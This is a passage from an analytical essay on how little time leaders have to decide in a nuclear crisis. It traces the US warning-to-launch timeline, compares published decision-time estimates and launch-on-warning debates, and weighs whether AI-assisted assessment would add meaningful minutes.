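# Short decision times in nuclear crises and the case for using AI to speed warning and advice to leaders

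## From a detected launch to a leader's order, minute by minute

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the larger powers among them watch constantly for an incoming attack. The intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, sets the timetable for a response. It is launched from a silo or a mobile launcher on land and takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Its engines burn for only a few minutes, after which the warheads coast through space to their targets and cannot be called back. In that half hour, the country under attack must detect the launch, judge whether it is real, reach its leader and explain the situation. If the leader wants to fire back before the warheads land, an order must also reach the launch crews in time. The sensors, command posts, links and procedures that connect a leader to the nuclear forces are called nuclear command, control and communications,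 or NC3. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates of more than 200 separate NC3 systems in the United States alone.

The shortage of time is one of the main arguments for using artificial intelligence in nuclear warning and decision-making. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes this statement and Cotton's promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person makes the decision before the system acts. How much time AI could save depends on how long each step takes now. This section traces the American procedures because far more is public about them than about those of any other nuclear state.

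In 2018, Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president longer to decide. The resulting paper, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. It divides the process into three phases. In situation assessment, officers and officials work out what is happening. In the development and evaluation of courses of action, they prepare responses and the president weighs them. In direction of the force, the order is sent and carried out.

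Chambers and colleagues think the people involved move back and forth between the first two phases, although most popular accounts describe all three as a fixed sequence. New information keeps arriving while the president considers the options, and a better picture of the attack changes which response fits. The less urgent the situation, the more often they can revisit each phase. The third phase may not follow at all, since the president can decline to launch.

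*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timetable. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, in the early 1970s, and later campaigned for tighter controls on their use. His timetable starts when Russian missiles leave the ground, and the minutes below count from then.

### Working out what is happening

At about minute 1, American satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket exhaust. They can track it while the engines burn, which takes four to seven minutes. The satellites immediately send their data to several warning centres, including those in the Pentagon, at Strategic Command in Nebraska, and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack.

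By minute 4 the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. People make this judgement, and they have about three minutes to do it. According to Chambers and colleagues, the analysts estimate the possible size of the attack and consider how plausible it is given the international situation. The same signal is stronger evidence of an attack during a war in Europe than in a calm period.

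Ground radars then check the satellite warning. The oldest sites, at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, cover the short routes over the Arctic. Two more, on Cape Cod and in California, date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the United States was worried about missiles from Soviet submarines off its coasts. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars send out radio waves and pick up the echo from the missile or warhead. American procedure requires confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles before officers treat an attack as a real threat. This rule, called dual phenomenology, helps prevent false alarms because sunlight on high cloud, for example, might fool an infrared sensor but will not produce a radar echo.

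Radar confirmation comes late, however. A satellite looks down and can detect a launch almost immediately, but a radar on the ground needs a clear line to its target, and the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile until it has climbed and travelled some way. In Blair's timetable, the radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. This fits the history of the system. The National Security Archive recounts from declassified documents that in the early 1960s, when the United States had only the Arctic radars, they gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, and that the warning became more robust when infrared satellites entered service in the early 1970s. Those satellites made the first alarm ten minutes or more earlier, but they did not speed up radar confirmation, which still comes with only fifteen to twenty minutes left in a thirty-minute flight.

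In Blair's account, the president therefore hears of the attack before the radars have confirmed it. This is consistent with the two-sensor rule, which governs the formal judgement that an attack is real. Hays suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The radars would then confirm the attack, or fail to, while the president was already on the line.

Analysts' warnings go through a series of scripted conference calls over secure links before they can reach the president. Hays describes an early conference to assess the warning data, a missile attack conference once the evidence of a launch strengthens, and a final one to oversee sending orders. Officers can end the process at any stage if they find the warning is false, and Chambers and colleagues note that many such conferences never involve the president. If confidence is medium or high at minute 4,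 the staff spend the next five minutes notifying the president and connecting whichever advisers they can reach.

Who calls the president is not fully settled. NORAD's superior is the secretary of defence, and by tradition the Pentagon's command centre may ask the secretary for approval before disturbing the president. If the secretary cannot be found, the centre may go straight to the White House. Blair adds that Strategic Command shares the duty to notify the president and may reach the president first, perhaps by calling the president's mobile phone directly, depending on how well its commander knows the president.

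### The president and the options

Between minutes 9 and 10, the commander of Strategic Command has about sixty seconds to describe the threat to the president, go through the possible responses and their consequences (in Blair's account, mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommend a response. From minute 10 to minute 17, the president receives updates, deliberates and may consult others. Radar data and revised predictions of where the warheads will land arrive during the same period, so the president is weighing responses while the warning teams are still working out the attack's size and targets.

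After a detected launch, the president has no time to develop a new war plan. A military aide who stays near the president carries a case, nicknamed the football, that holds war plans and secure communications equipment. The plans are prepared options that differ in their objectives and timing. Chambers and colleagues expect the president to rely on these options when time is shortest. With hours or days to decide, the president could ask Strategic Command and the regional commanders to adapt a plan or write a new one.

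The president can count on less advice than the number of people on the call suggests. Blair lists the chairman or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and ten other senior figures, including the secretaries of defence and state, but in exercises and real events some of them have failed to join in time. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Most would also be new to the process. Chambers and colleagues report that high-level advisers have generally neglected this part of their job since the end of the Cold War, and the language and procedure may confuse anyone who has not practised.

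The president alone decides whether to order a strike, a principle known as sole authority. Jacobson's *Q&A* (2018), an interview with Blair, points out that no member of the Cabinet can curb this power. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a page for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that the order travels within minutes and that the president cannot revoke it if the alarm turns out to be false. An earlier version of the page quotes the retired general Michael Hayden, who said on television that the system is "not designed to debate the decision".

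Sole authority also means that nobody can force the president to answer by minute 17. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president may take as long as he or she likes, or order nothing. The deadline comes from one option, firing the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. Military writers call this launch on warning, or launch under attack.

### From the order to the launch

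A president who chooses to launch tells the Pentagon's command centre which option to carry out. The officer demands proof of identity, and the president answers with a code from a card kept close at hand. Blair allows thirty seconds for this exchange. Between minutes 18 and 20 the centre writes and sends the launch order, an encrypted message about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, the codes that unlock the missiles and the codes that prove the order is genuine. The centre sends it simultaneously by satellite, ordinary radio, and very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. Only very-low-frequency radio waves penetrate seawater well enough to reach a submerged submarine.

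The missile crews need about two more minutes to compare the codes in the message with their own sealed codes, set the missiles to the chosen plan, unlock them and turn their keys. At least two people must act at each critical step, so that no officer can launch alone. The ICBMs leave their silos in a programmed sequence from minute 22 to minute 27. Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil between minutes 27 and 30.

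The rush in the first 27 minutes is only to launch the missiles in the silos. American submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the attack began.

### The arithmetic of decision time

Flight time is the interval between an enemy launch and the weapon's arrival. Warning time is shorter, because it begins only when a sensor detects the attack. Decision time is the part of warning time that the leader can use to decide, after assessment and briefing, and before the last moment at which an order can still be carried out. In a formula:

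**decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − reaching and briefing the leader − transmitting and carrying out the order**

The table applies it to round, illustrative numbers and then to Blair's timetable. The submarine missile's twelve-minute flight time is also illustrative.

| Minutes | ICBM | ICBM, assessment halved | Submarine missile | Submarine missile, assessment halved | Blair's timetable |
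|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Assessment | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Transmitting and carrying out the order | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| **Decision time** | **12** | **14.5** | **−6** | **−3.5** | **7** |

In the illustrative case, the leader has twelve minutes. Software that halved the assessment time would add two and a half minutes. For the submarine-launched missile, the stages other than assessment already take longer than the flight, so the leader could not fire before impact even with the software.

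Blair's column uses a flight time of 27 minutes because the first warheads may land then, and an officer who wants every missile out of its silo has to plan for those. The three minutes of assessment cover only the work up to the first confidence report. Blair does not subtract time for radar confirmation because it happens while the president deliberates, and subtracting it would count the same minutes twice. The formula treats the stages as happening one after another, a view that Chambers and colleagues reject, and the arithmetic works only if each minute is assigned to a single stage.

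With that caution, the formula implies that a tool can save no more time than the stages it speeds up now take. If AI made the initial assessment instantaneous, the president in Blair's account would have ten minutes instead of seven. Instant detection would add one more. Chambers and colleagues take a similar view of better sensors. In a large-scale attack, even perfect detection would provide "only additional seconds or minutes", because the missiles' flight time is fixed.

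Faster analysis would not shorten much of the remaining time. In Blair's timetable, telephoning the president and the advisers takes five minutes, and reading satellite data faster would not help officials reach a president who is asleep. Another ten minutes come after the decision, for writing the order, checking codes and the five-minute launch sequence. Software might shorten some of that, but the delay is partly deliberate, since the checks exist to stop a false or unauthorised order. No program can make a radar detect a warhead that is still below the horizon, so a leader who insists on confirmation from both satellites and radar has to wait for the missile to climb into view.

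A tool could still help without adding to the minutes available. Chambers and colleagues argue that a clear display of the situation would let a president understand it sooner, in a process that runs mostly on voice and video calls. That gain would fall within the last line of the table and depend on how people take in information under stress, so subtracting the table's times would not reveal it.

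### Why the published figures differ

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide range from two minutes to twelve. Blair, according to The Japan Times, gives the president "at most 10 minutes" to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles after a Russian launch of 100 ICBMs. His 2019 timetable leaves about seven. The journalist Annie Jacobsen gives six minutes from the moment the president has been told, a figure quoted in New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch*. Lewis gives "at best 2-3 minutes". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives the highest estimate, "at most twelve minutes".

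The last of these works also contains larger numbers that readers could easily mistake for decision time. It puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes of a half-hour flight. But those minutes must cover everything else, from the first satellite signal to the president's answer. A claim that the president has "under twenty minutes" is therefore true on this arithmetic but not very informative.

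Most of the remaining spread comes from when each author starts and stops counting, and Blair's timetable can produce nearly the whole range. If the warheads land at minute 30 instead of minute 27, the deadline for an order moves from minute 17 to minute 20, and the president has ten minutes, the same as Blair's figure in the newspaper. If the warheads land at minute 27 but the president's time begins only when the radars have finished confirming the attack, at minute 15, the president has two minutes. Lewis's low figure probably rests on a similar assumption, because he counts the check for a false alarm as time lost before the president can weigh anything, though other divisions of the half-hour would also give that figure.

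The end of the chain matters as much. Blair reserves ten minutes between the president's choice and the departure of the last missile. An estimate that allows two minutes for the launch and ignores the rest gives the president several more minutes to decide. The five-minute launch sequence is the largest item in Blair's reserve, and it counts only if the goal is to save all the missiles rather than to get the first ones away.

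These differences affect the case for AI. Saving three minutes would at least double the time Lewis gives the president but add only a quarter to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's twelve minutes. All the figures are reconstructions from public information. Chambers and colleagues could not discuss some operational details in the open version of their study and put supporting material in a classified annex.

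The minute-by-minute chain and all of these estimates also describe a single kind of crisis, a massive strike on the American silos. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, writes in his survey *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch on warning may leave "mere minutes" but that in other situations leaders may have days or weeks. Chambers and colleagues think the United States would most probably face a decision about nuclear use after an enemy had fired nuclear weapons in a regional war, where the pressure would build over hours or days with no fixed cut-off. They consider a massive strike on the silos the least likely of the cases they study, but also the gravest.

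### Submarines, gliders and neighbours

A missile's flight distance affects the time available for a decision more than any improvement in the chain could. A submarine can approach the coast before it fires, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives a flight time of 15 minutes for missiles from forward-deployed submarines, against 30 for missiles from another continent. In Blair's timetable, the stages other than the president's deliberation take 20 minutes, five more than the submarine missiles' flight. Missiles within reach of such an attack therefore could not be launched by the normal procedure before they were hit. The president would be deciding what to do afterwards, with whatever survived.

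Cruise missiles are slow, but they are even worse for the defender because they fly low, under engine power, and launch without the large plume of a ballistic missile. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving leaders no warning time.

Russia's leaders have less time than America's. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, estimates that Russian radars would give about seven to eight minutes' warning of American submarine missiles, a quarter to a third of the warning that American leaders can expect. In his analysis, the first alarm has to come from the radars because Russia's newest satellites still view launches at the edge of the Earth's disc, and Russia has given up on using them for general global surveillance. In the illustrative case above, eight minutes of warning would leave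 no time for a decision or an order, since assessment takes five minutes and reaching and briefing the leader takes three. Halving the assessment time would give a Russian leader two and a half minutes to think, but still no time to launch.

Many arguments for faster decisions cite hypersonic weapons, but the argument from their speed is weak at intercontinental range. Hays puts warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes and says that regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic systems might leave only minutes. The first two involve short distances, and only the third depends on speed. Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound. An ordinary ICBM that covers 9,000 kilometres in thirty minutes already averages five kilometres a second, almost fifteen times the speed of sound. A hypersonic glider rides up on the same sort of rocket and then glides through the upper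 atmosphere, where the air slows it down. There is no reason to expect it to arrive much earlier than a ballistic warhead launched from the same place, and its rocket plume is just as visible to an infrared satellite.

A glider does delay confirmation by radar, because it flies lower than a ballistic warhead and so comes over the radar's horizon later. It can also turn, so its early path does not reveal its target. Chambers and colleagues say that American satellites and radars are poorly placed to detect and characterise such vehicles. Hays notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in the summer of 2021 China tested a system that sends a glider part of the way round the Earth in orbit and could approach from the south. That route from China to the United States takes longer than the shorter one over the Arctic. Satellites might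 report the launch half an hour or more before impact, while the confirmation required by the two-sensor rule might come only in the last few minutes. In an intercontinental attack, then, hypersonic weapons can shorten the time left after confirmation, but the time left after the first alarm stays about the same. The claim that they cut warning to a few minutes confuses these two periods.

Between neighbouring rivals, the flight is short whatever the weapon. Delhi and Islamabad are roughly 700 kilometres apart. A simple formula for a projectile launched at 45 degrees over level ground, with range *R* and gravitational acceleration *g*, gives a flight time of √(2*R*/*g*), which for that distance is a little over six minutes. The engine burn adds perhaps another minute. This rough estimate is no substitute for data on real missiles, but the flight would still be short even if the estimate were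 off by a lot. In the illustrative case, the order alone took eight minutes to transmit and carry out, which is longer than the whole estimated flight.

The institutions in South Asia also differ from the American ones. Saltini and colleagues describe centralised structures under collective oversight. India has a Political Council under the prime minister, supported by an Executive Council. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also led by the prime minister, with the Strategic Plans Division in charge of nuclear matters. Assembling a council to confer takes longer than reaching a single president by telephone. Both countries also keep their command centres close to their political capitals, which raises the worry that one strike could destroy the leadership and its means of control together. An Indian or Pakistani leader who wanted time to deliberate over a nuclear response would have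 to do so either before the first launch or after the first explosion.

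## Why there is a deadline, and how it could be removed

A missile's flight time sets a deadline for the leader of the target country only if the attack would destroy weapons or communications that the leader needs. A president who knows that enough weapons will survive, along with someone entitled to order their use and a way to send the order, can wait for the explosions, find out what they destroyed, and decide hours or days later.

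The case for deciding before impact rests on four premises:

1. Incoming warheads can destroy missiles in their silos.
2. Nobody can move those missiles to safety in time.
3. The surviving weapons, chiefly those on submarines at sea, would not be enough for the leader's purposes.
4. The leader, or the links that carry the leader's orders, might not survive the attack.

The threat to the silos sets no deadline if the silos would survive an attack, their missiles could be moved, or the submarines were enough to retaliate on their own. But even then, the danger to the leader and the command links can set a deadline by itself, because surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can order them to fire.

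### Silos and submarines

Silos are fixed, so an attacker can locate them in peacetime. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) calls the American silo force highly vulnerable, but destroying all of it would be a huge undertaking. The silos are spread over five states (National Defense University Press, 2025). Each missile carries one warhead, and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (UNDEF, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of an annual count in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the total at 400. If an attacker assigned two warheads to each silo, for example, the attack would take 800 warheads.

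In 2019 Chambers and colleagues thought only Russia had enough weapons to contemplate this, but China may join it. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, though not all of them could reach the United States (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). An attack on a handful of silos would put little pressure on the president, who would still have hundreds of ICBMs.

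Nobody can move a Minuteman out of its silo in half an hour because the United States chose to base its missiles in fixed silos. Chambers and colleagues call a mobile ICBM the most straightforward way to make the American force much more survivable, though it would be costly and politically unpopular. They report that the Obama administration considered one as a way to increase decision time and decided against it. Crews can already fly bombers to other bases if the warning is long enough, and a submarine under threat can take steps to protect itself. Silo missiles are unusual because officers can see an attack on them coming and cannot move them, but can fire them before the warheads arrive.

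The premise about submarines is the disputed one. Submarines carry about 970 of the 1,770 deployed US warheads, according to the count that UNDEF summarises. An attack could destroy any boats in port, but Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to those on patrol. Whether the surviving boats carry enough warheads depends on which targets the president wants to hit.

Blair and colleagues' own target list has 445 aimpoints, including leadership sites, banks, transport networks, oil refineries and power plants. They assume that conventional and cyber weapons would cover 30 per cent, leaving about 312 for nuclear weapons. Three submarines at sea, with 128 warheads each, would carry 384. A list that also includes the enemy's nuclear forces has 905 aimpoints, about 634 of them for nuclear weapons, and five submarines at sea would carry 640 warheads. On this arithmetic, neither list requires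 missiles in silos. The longer list, however, leaves almost no spare warheads to make up for missiles that fail or submarines that an enemy sinks. The plan also keeps bombers in reserve in case someone learns to find submarines.

The choice of targets also affects how urgent a strike is. A president who wants to destroy the enemy's remaining nuclear forces, in what planners call a counterforce strike, has a reason to hurry because enemy missiles may be gone by the next day, while a target such as an oil refinery will still be there. Even then, launching on warning saves the American ICBMs from destruction but does little to speed up the reply. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose cannons* that American ICBMs and submarine missiles would both reach Russia 50 to 60 minutes after the Russian launch, although the submarines would fire later.

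### The leader and the command links

Blair considers the command system the weak point of retaliation. Submarines could last for days, weeks or months after an attack, but he expects the network that carries their orders to collapse within minutes or hours. During the Cold War, he writes, a few dozen warheads aimed at command posts and communications sites might have been enough to disable it. The best hope of ordering retaliation was Looking Glass, a rotating fleet of aircraft that kept a general or admiral in the air around the clock. Analysts then found that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could leave the pilot unable to steer. Engineers have since protected command aircraft against such pulses, but the threats to satellites and computer networks have grown.

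Launch on warning began partly as a way round this weakness. In the 1960s planners devised a procedure for getting a decision before impact, and infrared satellites made it workable in the early 1970s. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also authorised senior commanders to launch if an attack had cut them off from the country's leaders, though Kennedy only left Eisenhower's instructions in force. This arrangement, called pre-delegation, made waiting less dangerous, but it also meant a general could start a full-scale nuclear strike. Blair reports that the Clinton administration withdrew these permissions around 1993. Automated retaliation is also meant to allow a response when leaders are cut off.

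Chambers and colleagues are less pessimistic. They point to a minimal communications system designed to survive a nuclear attack, and to the legal line of succession if the president dies. But they accept that Russia and China can attack warning and communications satellites. They also accept that a president who doubted that communications would keep working, or who expected to be killed, might feel pressure to launch at once.

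Launch on warning is a poor remedy for this danger, because the attack most likely to kill the president without notice would come from submarines near the coast, and their missiles would arrive before the normal launch procedure could finish. Deciding faster would not let a president meet that deadline, but communication links and successors that survive the attack would remove it.

### The study for Congress

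The study by Chambers and colleagues is the most detailed official study of these questions available to the public. Congress required it in section 1669 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of reducing the role of launch on warning in nuclear planning. After negotiations with the Senate, Congress asked more broadly about the benefits and risks of giving the president more time to decide.

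The team reviewed official documents and earlier studies, then interviewed 33 people, including retired heads of Strategic Command and current and former officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House. It drew up ideas for relieving time pressure, refined them in a workshop, and tried them in two table-top exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis scenario. The team identified three circumstances in which a president might want to use nuclear weapons promptly.

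| Circumstance | Time to decide | What waiting could cost |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy has used nuclear weapons, and the United States wants to deter further use | Hours or a few days | Further strikes, lost ground, wavering allies |
| The United States wants to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before their use | Minutes or hours if the warning is explicit, otherwise unclear | The enemy fires or hides the weapons |
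| An attack threatens American nuclear forces or command links | Minutes | Silo missiles, or the ability to send an order |

The middle case is most plausible against a country with a modest arsenal, such as North Korea. Chambers and colleagues think that Russia and China have too many survivable weapons for an American strike to prevent serious retaliation, although a president whose country had already suffered millions of casualties might still try to limit further damage. If intelligence clearly showed that an enemy was about to fire, the president could have only minutes to order such a strike, but the signs would often be more ambiguous and the deadline less definite. A massive attack already on its way to the American silos would leave only minutes in any case.

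A hurried president could go wrong by acting or by failing to act. The president might launch on a false alarm, which the team considers extremely unlikely. The team considers it a greater danger that the president would answer a real attack with a strike that kills far more people than intended or provokes a larger attack. The president might also fail to act in time when a strike would have helped. For example, a president who did not trust the assessment might hold back, and the enemy might then fire again. Advocates of more decision time rarely dwell on failures to act, which could become more common under a slower procedure that prevents mistaken launches.

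The study's method supports some of its conclusions better than others. People who have run the system can say where it is confusing, which advisers are unprepared and which links tend to fail, and an exercise can show whether a new checklist helps. Neither their experience nor an exercise can measure how much deterrence would weaken if the United States gave up prompt launch, because that depends on what leaders in Moscow or Beijing would do. The team calls many of its conclusions subjective and says it would have benefited from more contact with regional commands, intelligence agencies and former senior political leaders. The lack of political leaders is a serious gap because only a politician can make the decision being studied.

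### Ways to relieve the pressure without AI

Chambers and colleagues list four ways to relieve time pressure: get more time, use the available time better, reduce the need for a quick decision, or remove the option of making one.

More time could come from watching for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. American watch teams did this daily during the Cold War, but the practice has since declined. Spotting preparations could start the discussion much earlier, while better sensors might add seconds or minutes after a launch. Analysts might read too much into the signs, but the team considers that risk manageable because a warning would lead officials to plan, not to fire. This is reasonable as long as the enemy does not notice the planning and mistake it for preparations to strike.

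To use the time better, the team recommends a handbook for crises with each nuclear-armed adversary that sets out who would do what and what information the president would want. Senior advisers could take part in an exercise every year, with a former elected official standing in if the president had no time to attend. The team also wants more reliable connections so that advisers can join the call from anywhere. It judges that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit for the least money. None of this requires new software, and much of it deals with stages that faster analysis of sensor data would not affect.

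These measures help a president meet a deadline, while others can remove it by making a quick decision unnecessary. The United States could send more submarines to sea in a crisis, put bombers on alert, or build command posts and communications that keep working after an attack. A president who is confident that these forces and links will survive has no need to decide within minutes, though losing the silos may still be a military setback. Conventional weapons able to destroy mobile missile launchers would help in a different case, by giving the president an alternative to a nuclear counterforce strike.

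The team rejects removing the option of prompt launch. It accepts that doing so would reduce the risk of a hasty mistake but thinks it would weaken deterrence too much.

### The case for ending launch on warning

Bruce Blair spent much of his career arguing the opposite. In 2018 Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, issued a plan by Blair and colleagues as a rebuttal to the Trump administration's nuclear policy. They propose that American nuclear weapons should only deter a nuclear attack, by threatening retaliation after it. The United States would promise never to use nuclear weapons first, stop targeting other countries' nuclear forces, and give up launching on warning. It would deploy 640 warheads on five new submarines, keep 40 bombers in reserve, and retire its silo-based ICBMs. The plan puts repairing the command links first, since a country that intends to absorb an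 attack before replying must be able to send orders afterwards. An earlier Global Zero commission under the retired general James Cartwright also called for retiring the ICBMs. Truthout's *Cartwright Report Calls for Nuclear Reductions* quotes its finding that missiles in fixed silos "depend heavily upon launch on warning for survival" in some attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has argued for taking nuclear weapons off high alert.

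These critics also reject the reassurance that the president can always decline to launch. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the American strategic forces, said that the military had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Blair, who quotes him, adds that people who stand in for the president in exercises still complain that the procedure pushes them into deciding too soon. Chambers and colleagues say that the scripts for the conference calls have become more conversational and that training now focuses less on a massive attack. Those changes answer part of the complaint, but the president will still be under pressure to decide if the call begins with only minutes left.

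The main argument for keeping the option is that it deters a Russian attack. Chambers and colleagues give two reasons. First, a Russian planner cannot count on destroying missiles that may be launched before Russian warheads reach them. Second, a president with only minutes to think might order a huge reply, so Moscow would find it harder to believe that it could strike and then persuade Washington to back down. Blair objects that the second reason treats the risk of a rash decision as an advantage.

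The team's position makes sense only if a president might well fire within minutes of a real attack but would almost never fire after a false alarm. It therefore depends on the attack assessment, which is the military's judgement of whether an attack is real, how large it is and what it is aimed at. The point about empty silos does not itself carry the risk of launching on a false alarm, but its value depends on how much the ICBMs add to the deterrence that submarines provide. An attacker who already expects several hundred submarine warheads in return has little to gain from destroying the ICBMs in their silos.

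NDU Press gives a different reason to keep ICBMs, which is that an enemy would have to use many of its warheads on the silos, leaving fewer for the rest of the country. This argument does not require launch on warning, because the silos would draw those warheads whether or not the missiles inside were launched. The United States could keep its ICBMs and stop planning to launch them before impact. Chambers and colleagues object that announcing such a change would weaken deterrence and that a secret change would probably leak.

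Lowering alert levels, or de-alerting, would go further. It means physically changing a weapon so that nobody can fire it for a set period, usually many hours or days in the proposals. Blair and colleagues would store the weapons apart from their missiles and aircraft, under monitoring. The usual objection, which the official nuclear review of 2010 also made, is that both sides would race to restore their weapons in a crisis, and each might be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Chambers and colleagues add that crews would lose practice and might make mistakes when the weapons returned to alert.

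The race to put missiles back on alert is dangerous if de-alerting leaves a country with few survivable weapons. If enough submarines remain at sea and ready to fire, an enemy gains little by striking before the ICBMs are back on alert. Retiring the ICBMs would avoid the race, since no missiles would be left in the silos to put back on alert. Neither de-alerting nor retiring the ICBMs would protect the command links, so a president who feared losing those links would still have a deadline.

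### American, Chinese and Russian postures

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning but says it does not depend on that option. According to Blair, the 2013 presidential guidance told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning while keeping it available. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* attributes a similar view to the Biden administration. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, writes that the country "employs a launch on warning policy", which makes an option sound like a standing plan.

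The current Trump administration has not issued a full nuclear policy of its own. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 review from Trump's first term was sufficient (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). That review called for forces able to act "as promptly as is necessary to pose credible threats". Two weeks after Colby's testimony, another official told Congress about a narrower "nuclear strategy review" (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026).

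That review could change the case for prompt launch. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026), citing NBC News, reports that Colby wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it uses them. A quick strike is most valuable for this mission, and surviving submarines are least likely to be enough for it. If planners gave it less weight, the president would lose less by waiting. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that in August Colby and the head of Strategic Command also previewed more options for limited nuclear use. Decisions about limited use would more often come in a regional war, with hours or days to think. Neither change would end launch on warning by itself, and the review was still under way in September.

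China appears to be acquiring the option that American critics want to abandon. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes work on an "early warning counterstrike", which it likens to launch on warning. According to the report, as quoted by Korda, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm it. Those times are close to the American ones, but they don't include the time Chinese leaders would need to confer and decide.

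The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos in three new missile fields. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the fields with commercial satellite images, has not found enough evidence to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* quotes a Chinese policy paper that mentions improving early warning and "rapid response" but does not confirm the American claim. If the Pentagon is right about the silos, China is creating a problem for itself that the United States already has, because fixed missiles, unlike hidden mobile launchers, give leaders a reason to fire before an attack lands.

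Russia has long had the means to launch on warning. In the early 1980s, according to Blair, the Soviet Union acquired satellites that could detect launches, about a decade after the United States did. Korda writes that Russia, like the United States, relies on dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, before authorising a retaliatory launch. This is hard to reconcile with Postol's analysis, in which the first alarm has to come from Russia's radars. Russia may have such a rule but be unable to follow it in the few minutes that a submarine attack would allow.

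Russia also depends more on land-based missiles than the United States does. Chambers and colleagues note that Russia keeps most of its mobile nuclear forces in garrison or port in peacetime, and infer that it does not expect a surprise attack. But in a crisis, any launchers that had not dispersed would be vulnerable, and Russian leaders would have a stronger reason than American ones to fire early. Russia has shown little interest in lowering alert levels together with the United States. Among the alternatives, Chambers and colleagues mention an old proposal for the United States to help Russia improve its warning system, since a Russian false alarm could lead to a missile strike on American cities.

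## False warnings and what extra minutes are good for

A country that plans to launch on warning has to tell a real attack from a false alarm within minutes. American and Soviet warning systems both raised false alarms during the Cold War, and in every known case someone recognised the error before a leader ordered a launch. How they recognised it matters for the case for AI, because software can speed up a wrong assessment as easily as a right one.

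False indications were routine. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts 1,544 conferences that American officers held in 1979 over harmless sensor readings or changes to the sensors. The officers held another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the eighteen months to June 1980, they escalated only four times to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never convened the final conference, which brings in the president.

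### The Moon, a test and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960 the new warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack to NORAD with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected its own signals reflected from the Moon rising over Norway. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, takes these details from an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who adds that the station found the explanation before NORAD had told the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) confirms that people quickly recognised the report as false. The 99.9 per cent presumably measured how well the echoes fitted an attack compared with the other causes the designers had considered, which did not include the Moon.

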